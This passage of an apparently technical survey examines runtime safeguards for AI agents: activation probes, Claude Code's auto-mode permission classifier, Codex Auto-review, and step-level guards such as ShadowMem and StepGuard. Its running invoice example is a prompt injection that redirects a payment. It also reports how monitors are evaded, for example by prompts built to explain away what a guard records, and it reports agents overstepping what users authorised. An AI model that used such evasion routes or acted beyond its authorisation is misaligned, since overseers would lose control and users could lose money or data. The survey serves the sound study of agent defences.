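where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. A low score on the opening then hardly affects the total, even if the conversation later turns harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily, as it should, because in use a single alarm can block the rest of the answer. The averaging keeps one odd token from raising an alarm by itself.

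In the full system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier make fewer of the same mistakes than two text classifiers would. Overlapping mistakes were a problem for SelfDefend when it used GPT-4 to guard GPT-4.

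Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system normally logs its verdicts without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. An earlier version without the probe flagged slightly fewer, 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computation. In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks, paid testers found no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

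Google DeepMind's probes screen only what users send to Gemini, and they look for requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple probe missed 99.13% of attacks in long prompts. The probe averaged its score over all tokens, so a large amount of ordinary code outweighed a short harmful request. If 50 tokens score +4 each and 900,000 score −1 each, the average is still almost exactly −1. The team's preferred design computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. It missed 3.03% of them.

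Disguised requests were much harder to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the preferred probe missed 42.46% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when asked to classify the same prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, but they recommend combining the probe with Flash. When Flash checked only the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

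More recent systems also rely on activations. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists probe classifiers among the safeguards against cyber misuse. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had added activation classifiers to the monitoring in its research infrastructure. The classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every sampled token and pass anomalies to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use.

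Zhang and colleagues point out that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind papers don't describe how the engine keeps each score matched to its request or how it holds back output. The companies may well handle both correctly, but outsiders can't tell from the published detection rates.

### What LMSM takes for granted

LMSM assumes that the operator, the model, the engine and the backends are trustworthy. The paper states that LMSM does not inherit a kernel's tamper resistance, so LMSM has to assume tamper resistance, the first of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. The paper suggests that trusted hardware could one day protect the gate and its records.

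The guarantees also cover only certain engine settings. LMSM will not start if the operator spreads a model over several processors with the usual forms of parallelism, which large models generally need. Its overhead was measured on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but its policies were tested only on the two small ones. Only the engine's operator can install the monitor.

The tests used standard single-message jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues did not test prompts designed to evade a particular probe, and they cite earlier work in which such attacks succeeded. Limiting the tests to single messages also excluded tool outputs, which make up most of what an agent reads.

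### The invoice

Suppose the company runs its payment agent on an engine with LMSM. When the model writes `pay(B, 480)`, the release gate holds the text until the policy check is complete. The harness can't execute the call in the meantime, because it hasn't received it.

A payment of 480 euros to a supplier is ordinary office work and doesn't violate the policy. A content probe responds to the kinds of text its developer fitted it to detect, such as text about weapons or malware. Under the Anytime schedule, every token of the call would most likely score low, and the gate would release it. Under Checkpoint, if the model writes the call without much reasoning first, the output ends before token 64 and the outcome is "not reached". If the operator releases outputs with that outcome, the money goes to account B unchecked. Refusing them would also block `pay(A, 480)`.

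A broader list of forbidden topics might not help. Anthropic says the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 target ransomware, data theft and similar activities, but not fraud, scams or general financial crime, though separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. Even a probe fitted to fraud would probably detect someone planning it, so it would probably miss this case, where the user is honest.

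Zhang and colleagues suggest a more promising backend, a probe that detects when a model drifts from the user's task after reading injected instructions. Such probes exist, but the team did not test one in LMSM. It might catch an injection that gives the agent a new task, but it might miss this one because the agent is still paying the invoice it was asked to pay.

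## A companion classifier that approves tool calls

A classifier at the tool call can check whether the user authorised a particular action, whereas a content probe looks for forbidden topics. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has offered such a classifier since March 2026 in a setting called auto mode. It reviews actions that users previously had to approve themselves, one at a time.

### Approval fatigue

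In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before most commands and file edits. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

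The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

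*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A reviewer who gets five requests a day can read each one carefully, but one who gets five hundred will probably approve a malicious request as routinely as the rest.

Auto mode is mainly for users who turn permission prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic announced auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, and made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. In newer versions it is the default for terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

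### From tool call to verdict

Each tool call goes through these steps, with a few exceptions.

1. Claude Code compares the call with the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as a rule that allows every Python command.
2. File reads, searches and edits inside the project directory run without a check, except for edits to protected files such as Claude Code's own settings. This keeps routine coding fast, and the user can review the edits later through version control.
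3. Other calls, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to the classifier, which is a second language model. In the first stage it outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs.
4. If it does flag the call, the classifier reads the same input again with a different final instruction, which tells it to reason before deciding. This second verdict settles the matter.

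When the classifier blocks a call, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. In the original version, a run with no user present ended at this limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working.

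According to the documentation, Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's servers do the checking and return no verdict. It can also deny a call if a user's own script changes the arguments after the check but before the call runs.

The default policy has more than 20 block rules, written in ordinary language. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review. Some are absolute, while the user can override others by describing the exact action. Anthropic gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository. The user has to ask for it specifically, as in "force-push this branch", because a general request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it.

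The classifier treats everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block that call, because the job might belong to someone else.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except read-only lookups) and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages and all tool results.

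Removing the agent's messages from the classifier's input prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. Before deleting something, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion earlier, and a classifier that read this might allow it.

Removing the tool results keeps planted text away from the classifier. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still reject the call because nothing in the user's request calls for sending passwords to a stranger. SelfDefend's shadow model had to read the attacker's text to screen it, whereas an attacker can influence this classifier only through the tool call, which also has to work as a command.

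Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse on a set of real cases where the agent had overstepped. Showing it only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier can't check facts that appear only in the tool results. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes a similar problem with software packages. A project's instructions include a step where the agent fetches model files with a particular tool before running the tests, and that tool steals data. The command looks like ordinary setup, and Willison doubts that any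 version of auto mode could stop it.

Anthropic has closed some of these gaps by having the harness collect facts itself. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved changes, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether any work would be lost. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public. Operators can write a script that adds notes for the classifier to a tool's result. Each addition depends on someone anticipating which fact will matter, and a note that copied text from a malicious email would again expose the classifier to the attacker's words.

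The classifier rereads the user's instructions from the conversation at every check, so it loses a restriction such as "don't push" if compaction removes the message that contains it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that needs a firm guarantee.

When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the task appears where a user's message would normally be, so everything the subagent does can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts and reviews the subagent's work before the main agent reads the result.

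A separate scanner reads tool results before the agent does. If it flags a possible attempt to hijack the agent, it adds a warning but still delivers the text. An injected instruction therefore succeeds only if the agent follows it despite any warning and the classifier approves the resulting tool call.

### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic published these results with the engineering account of the original version. They are self-reported and come from the company's own data.

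| Test set | Type of error | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

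The second stage can only release calls that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false positives but adds false negatives. Based on the published rates, it cleared about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct alarms on overeager actions. This trade-off is good if harmful actions are rare and most of them do limited damage, but it is less attractive for an agent that can move large sums of money.

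The 17% is also uncertain, because 52 cases are few. It corresponds to nine misses. The Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating the range of true rates compatible with a small sample, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 9/52$, $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% after stage one can't be a simple count out of 52, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

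In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

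### Ten harmful actions in ten thousand

A false positive rate of 0.4% looks small beside a false negative rate of 17%, but harmless actions are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls that reach the classifier, and 10 of them are harmful. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would make these decisions:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful calls | about 8 | about 2 |
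| 9,990 harmless calls | about 40 | about 9,950 |

The chance that a blocked call is really harmful is

$$\frac{0.83 \times 10}{0.83 \times 10 + 0.004 \times 9{,}990} \approx 0.17$$

About one block in six is therefore correct. The first stage alone would produce roughly 850 false blocks for nine catches, or about one correct block in 92. The main reason for having a second stage is to reduce these false alarms, since a user who faced 850 of them would soon return to approving everything.

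Forty false blocks are tolerable because a block doesn't end the session. According to Anthropic, each one usually leads to a single retry. The two misses are harder to accept, and given the interval above, there could be one to three.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, reports that the payroll company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective. But the figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the classifier stopped, because false alarms could account for all of it. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

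### Tests designed to be difficult

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, tested auto mode on tasks where the agent could easily overstep the limits of the user's permission. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the system also has similarly named jobs that belong to other people or other tickets. Across 128 prompts covering four kinds of maintenance work, the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

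Of these, 160 went to the classifier. It allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions, a false negative rate of 70.3%, and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones. Including the file edits that skip the classifier, 81% of all unauthorised actions went through. The share of tasks completed safely was 32.8% with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while the benchmark deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Another language model also judged which actions were authorised, though a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases. Even so, the results suggest that the classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how clearly the user has stated what is allowed. The classifier also doesn't receive tool results, such as a list of jobs and their owners,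 and this may have contributed to its errors.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because the classifier received more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

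### The comparison with human approvers

Even a classifier that misses some harmful actions may be better than a tired user. Anthropic tested this before changing the default, by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, worked in a prepared environment and approved or refused Claude Code's requests. Once in each session, the text of a prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run, even if the tester approved it.

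The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so combining the two would have caught 943, hardly more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

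The experiment has several weaknesses.

- The testers were working in somebody else's environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of work.
- The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the classifier's known misses are cases where the danger is plain but the user's consent is not. A dangerous command inserted at random probably also has little to do with the task, which makes it easier for a classifier that checks actions against the user's request.
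- Anthropic gives no false positive rates for either side in this experiment.
- Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant human approval, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

In a smaller experiment, by contrast, people who judged each action themselves did at least as well as an automated reviewer at blocking excessive actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. Compared with the standing rules, individual decisions blocked 20.1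 percentage points more of the excessive actions, and automated review blocked 14.5 points more.

The two studies are compatible. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal, so they had reason to stay alert. A developer who gets hundreds of prompts, with perhaps one bad command among them, has no such reason. Human review seems to work when requests are few, and a classifier could keep them few by handling the routine cases.

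Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, though, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Vorwerck describes one Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production systems. Anthropic still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to such systems.

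### Automated approval in Codex

In April 2026, OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to Codex. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can reach. When the agent needs to go beyond those limits, it requests approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what this second agent can see, which is an important difference from Anthropic's design.

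| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | On calls not settled by the user's rules or exempt from review | When an action needs approval to cross the sandbox boundary |
| User's messages | Included | Included |
| Tool results | Withheld | Relevant ones included |
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Included |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
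| After repeated denials | Returns to user prompts after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

OpenAI's reviewer can check a claim against the evidence the agent found, but that evidence may contain an attacker's text. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

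Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use of Auto-review with a sample of 10,000 actions. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, and only three actions led to a question for the user.

In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three attack categories. The prompt injection rate falls to 90.2% when all attack categories are included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI generated its cases while Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions.

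In one evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, a company called Trajectory Labs tested both products on the same 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each ten times with the same browser tools. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

With permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks against the Claude models succeeded, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and Auto-review prevented about two thirds of these. The test therefore shows that these Claude models resist such injections well, but it gives better evidence for the value of OpenAI's reviewer than for Anthropic's. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

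Both companies say their reviewers can make mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. Each verdict also concerns a single proposed action, whereas some other guards keep a memory of the whole run to detect harm spread over several steps.

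### The invoice

Suppose the payment agent runs in Claude Code with auto mode on. The classifier receives the user's message, "pay this invoice", and the requested call, `pay(B, 480)`. It doesn't receive the email or the supplier's entry in the register, so it can't tell where the account number came from. In the good run, its input is the same except that the call names account A.

Nothing in that input shows which account is right. If the classifier applies its rule about details the agent chose, it blocks both payments, because the user never named an account. If it accepts "pay this invoice" as permission for the payment, it allows both. The scanner reads the email, but it would probably miss the planted line, as SelfDefend would. Even if it caught the line, it could only add a warning.

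The user could solve the problem by typing "pay 480 euros to account A", which would give the classifier something to compare with `pay(B, 480)`. But the user would then have to look up the account, which was part of the job they gave the agent. An ask rule on `pay` would show the user account B before the transfer, but would help only if the user noticed that the account was wrong.

An operator could also attach a script to `lookup_supplier` that passes the registered account to the classifier as a note. This comes closer to a shadow stack, because the correct value reaches the classifier without going through the agent. The comparison would still depend on a language model's judgement, and somebody would have to write the script before the attack.

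A reviewer like the one in Codex could see both the email and the register entry, and might notice that the accounts differ. It would also read the planted line, which offers a plausible explanation for the difference.

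## A small guard model that remembers the whole run

Auto mode judges each proposed action separately, but an attacker can build a harmful result from actions that each look harmless. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an office agent to find a strategy document, look up a contact at another company, and email the document to that contact. Each step is routine office work, but together the steps send a confidential document outside the company. In the final call, the agent asks the recipient to treat the material as confidential but identifies the attachment only as file 2, so a guard that reads only that call can't see what the document contains.

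If a guard rereads the full history before every call, the number of tokens it processes grows with the square of the run's length. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, it processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens over 20 turns. A guard that reads only the latest turn processes 20,000, but by the time of the email it no longer has the search result with the document's contents. ShadowMem, built by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (a different team from SelfDefend's), instead keeps a short security record and updates it as the run goes on.

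### The record and the judge

ShadowMem has two parts, a memory manager $M$ that writes the record and a judge $J$ that rules on each action. At turn $t$ they work as follows.

1. The agent proposes a tool call $a_t$, and the harness holds it.
2. The manager reads the old record $m_{t-1}$ and the previous turn $s_{t-1}$, which consists of the last call, its result and any new message from the user. It then writes a new record, $m_t = M(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1})$.
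3. The judge reads the new record and the proposed call, and outputs a decision and a reason, $(d_t, e_t) = J(a_t \mid m_t)$.
4. If the judge approves, the harness executes the call. If it rejects, the run stops and a human operator receives the reason.

One small model, Qwen3-4B, fills both roles under different prompts. The record briefly lists the user's intent, any security concerns, and any resemblance to known attacks, such as redirecting a payment or deleting files to hide evidence. The manager has to rewrite the whole record each time instead of adding to it, so that it doesn't grow with the run.

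In the email example, the record showed after the search that the document was marked confidential. After the lookup, it also showed that the recipient worked elsewhere. The judge approved the search and the lookup but rejected the email.

The same example shows how a summary can go wrong. The first record described the recipient as a potential partner. The third called him an executive at a competitor, although the document named two other companies as competitors. The judge reads only the record, so it could not check this. The manager's prompt also includes the pending call, and the third record ended by recommending that the email be blocked, which largely decided the case before the judge read it.

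Wang and colleagues took the idea from the shadow stack but say the two are not equivalent. Malicious intent can't be checked with an equality test, as return addresses can. And although the agent can't write to the record directly, what it does and reads still influences what the manager writes.

### Training both roles together

The team trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for the same input, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely.

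The judge's reward is simple: +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. GPT-5.4 had labelled the actions in advance, and human checkers found 98.1% of the labels correct. The manager's reward is harder to define, because a detail can seem unimportant when the manager reads it and turn out to be decisive several turns later. Its record therefore earns credit for later decisions too:

$$R_{\text{mem}}(m_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\,\mathbb{1}[d_k \text{ is correct}]$$

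Here $T$ is the last turn, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the credit fades. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the first record in a three-turn run earns 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.3125 if all three decisions are correct. If the manager leaves out "Confidential" and the judge then approves the email, the first record earns 1.25. The gap is small, but GRPO compares outputs within a group, so it can favour the record that kept the word.

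A penalty applies to records longer than 2,500 characters. Each role learns only from its own reward, so the manager gets no credit for a well-written verdict. The system treats malformed output from the judge as a rejection, because a broken check must never count as permission.

### Results on chained attacks

Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem on an agent running GPT-5.1, using an attack that plans a chain of innocent-looking tool calls and refines it until it works. They also tested simpler versions, in which the judge reads the raw history without a record.

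| Guard | Attack success | Benign tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0 |
| Judge alone, Qwen3-4B, untrained | 62.5% | 79.2% | 12,900 |
| Judge alone, GPT-5-mini, untrained | 37.5% | 50.0% | 12,700 |
| Judge alone, Qwen3-4B, trained | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Record and judge, Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7,300 |
| Record and judge, only the judge trained | 12.5% | 88.9% | 6,700 |
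| Record and judge, both trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

Without training, the version with a record blocked every action, including harmless ones. GPT-5-mini did the same when it played both roles. A model told to list security concerns will usually find some, and an untrained judge that reads the list rejects the action.

The percentages are less precise than they look because they come from few test tasks. The team started with 247 malicious and 88 benign tasks and used 206 and 70 of them for training, which leaves 41 malicious and 18 benign. But every attack rate in the table is a multiple of 1/24, and 8.3% of 41 is not a whole number, so the attack rates probably come from 24 attacks. That would mean 15, 9 and 4 attacks succeeded against the three judges working alone, and 2 against the full system. Most of the benign rates fit 18 tasks, so 94.4% would be 17 of them.

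The 95% Wilson interval for 2 successful attacks in 24 is about 2% to 26%. For the trained judge alone, which missed 4, it is about 7% to 36%. Training clearly helped, since it reduced the judge's misses from 15 to 4. The record's contribution to security is much less certain, because a difference of two attacks could easily be chance. The effect of $\gamma$ is also uncertain, because attack success rose by only one attack with $\gamma = 0$ (to 12.5%) and two with $\gamma = 0.99$ (to 16.7%).

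The saving in tokens is easier to accept. The full system used 46% fewer tokens than the trained judge alone, even though the attacks averaged only 3.43 turns, and the saving should grow in longer runs. Using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily reduce delay, however, because the manager and the judge run one after the other and the tool call waits for both.

ShadowMem usually detected an attack when the agent proposed the harmful action, and rarely earlier. That is soon enough to stop the action if the harness holds the call for checking. But the longest attack lasted 24 turns, and coding agents can make hundreds of calls in a run, so it is still unclear how well a short record would work over a long run.

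### Results on injected instructions

A second set of tests is closer to the invoice case, because the user is honest and the attacker controls what the agent reads. The tasks come from the banking and Slack parts of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In one run, the user asked the agent to read a web page. The page contained instructions to search a colleague's inbox for a made-up permission token, and later tool results contained instructions to send another colleague a phishing link. ShadowMem rejected every injected action and approved the agent's requests for the page.

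With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the full system cut the average success rate of five kinds of attack from 49.3% to 0.7%, while the share of benign tasks completed fell only from 62.2% to 59.5%. With the trained judge alone, 5.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 51.4% of benign tasks. The attack rates are consistent with 2 successes in 280 runs against the full system and 15 in 280 against the judge alone. The 95% intervals, roughly 0.2% to 2.6% and 3.3% to 8.6%, don't overlap, so this is better evidence that the record improves security.

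The result is weaker evidence of how the guard handles unfamiliar attacks. Wang and colleagues split the test cases at random between training and evaluation, so the guard had already been trained on the same five kinds of attack it was tested on, and probably on many of the same attacker goals.

### Labelling each step

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, give a general definition of the task that such guards perform, which they call step-level detection. The guard has to label a proposed call before it runs:

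$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, \mathcal{T})$$

The inputs are the proposed action $a_t$, the history $H_t$ of earlier actions and results, the user's request $u$ and the descriptions $\mathcal{T}$ of the available tools. The label $y_t$ is safe, controversial or unsafe. Because the label depends on all of these inputs, the same call can be safe in one run and unsafe in another. ShadowMem performs a similar task but replaces the full history with its record.

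Mou and colleagues found that unsafe calls result from either a malicious user or an injected instruction, and that they use either a harmful tool or a harmless tool with risky arguments. In the invoice attack, an injected instruction leads to a call to a harmless tool with a risky argument.

Their benchmark, TS-Bench, contains 7,188 labelled steps for evaluation. They also trained a guard, TS-Guard, to answer three questions about each step: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is connected to an injected instruction, and whether the action is safe. Each wrong answer costs a third of the reward. The published rates for the 1,220 steps taken from AgentDojo correspond to these counts:

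| Guard | Unsafe calls flagged, of 352 | Safe calls flagged, of 868 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 352 | 540 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77 | 33 |
| TS-Guard | 315 | 64 |

GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but also flagged 62% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues explain that many guards raise an alarm whenever the history contains an injection, even if the agent has ignored it. Llama Guard 3, which was made to moderate text, missed most of the unsafe calls. TS-Guard did much better than either without training on AgentDojo data, but it still missed about one unsafe call in ten.

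### After a block

ShadowMem ends the run when it rejects an action, so one injected sentence can stop an honest user's work. Mou and colleagues tested an alternative called TS-Flow, which returns the guard's feedback to the agent before the call runs and lets it choose another action. They compared it with LlamaFirewall, a system from Meta that ends the run, and used TS-Guard as the guard in both. These are the AgentDojo results for an agent running GPT-4o:

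| Response to a flagged call | Attack success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| End the run | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| Return feedback | 1.16% | 42.78% |

Feedback roughly doubled the number of completed tasks compared with ending the run, with barely any increase in successful attacks. The unguarded agent finished fewer tasks than the one with feedback, probably because it was carrying out the attacker's tasks instead. The comparison is imperfect because LlamaFirewall also had a separate filter for injected text. The benefit also depends on the agent. Qwen2.5-14B completed 42.72% of tasks with feedback, 36.46% when the run was ended instead, and 42.57% with no guard.

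The content of the feedback made a large difference. On another benchmark, 7% of attacks succeeded when the Qwen agent received TS-Guard's full analysis, compared with 26.04% when it received only the safety rating. The guard was the same in both cases, so safety depended partly on how the agent responded. An agent told only that its call was unsafe may try a variation that the guard misses. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes don't take the feedback into account.

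Detailed feedback can also help an attacker. Wang and colleagues let an attacker posing as the user read the judge's reasons, and had a strong coding agent rewrite the prompts. Attack success against ShadowMem rose to 16.7%, and to 25% when the attacker could also read the record. The successful prompts gave an innocent explanation in advance for each fact the record would contain, and nothing in the run could confirm or contradict these explanations. A company could reasonably give its agent the judge's full reasons and show an untrusted user much less.

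*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious guard. It replaces an unsafe call with a message telling the agent to reconsider, but doesn't reveal its reasoning, so the agent has to find a safe action itself. A guard that rewrote the call, for example by changing the account number in a payment, would be making the payment decision as well as checking it, and its mistakes could send money to the wrong place.

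### Where step-level guards fail

StepGuard is another 4-billion-parameter model, and its training data address a common weakness of guards. If a payment tool appears mainly in attacks during training, a guard may learn to treat payments as dangerous. Zheng and colleagues therefore generated runs in matched groups of four. In the first run, the agent takes an unsafe action at a known step. The second and third are identical up to that step, but in the second the agent refuses the action, and in the third it recognises the risk and continues with a safe alternative. The fourth uses the same tools for an ordinary task. Because the same tools appear in safe and unsafe runs, the guard has to learn from the action and its context.

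During reinforcement learning, the team also gave more weight to whichever class of action, safe or unsafe, the guard was currently judging less accurately. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised task completion on AgentDojo from 85.3% to 90.7%, but it also raised attack success from 0.9% to 1.2%. Without a guard, 25.1% of the attacks succeeded. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, and together the checks added roughly 2.5 seconds to an average task.

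The guard did less well on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks, where 9.3% of attacks still succeeded. On AgentHarm, where the user's own requests are harmful, the guard reduced a score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of the benign tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

Zheng and colleagues examined all 575 of StepGuard's errors on five benchmarks, some of which asked it to judge completed runs. Of these errors, 268 were false negatives, with these main causes:

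| Cause of the miss | Errors | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious intent not recognised | 53 | 19.8% |
| Misunderstood what a tool does, or missed its malicious use | 47 | 17.5% |
| Authorisation or privacy violation | 47 | 17.5% |
| Harm that develops over several steps | 47 | 17.5% |
| Prompt injection that depends on context | 44 | 16.4% |
| Harmful misinformation or content | 18 | 6.7% |
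| Other | 12 | 4.5% |

The misses have no dominant cause, so no single correction would remove most of them. In one case, the agent submitted academic work under another person's identity. StepGuard found no injection, data leak or damage to a system and labelled the run safe. In the 47 multi-step errors, the guard had the earlier steps in its input but failed to connect them, so giving a model the history doesn't guarantee that it will use the right part.

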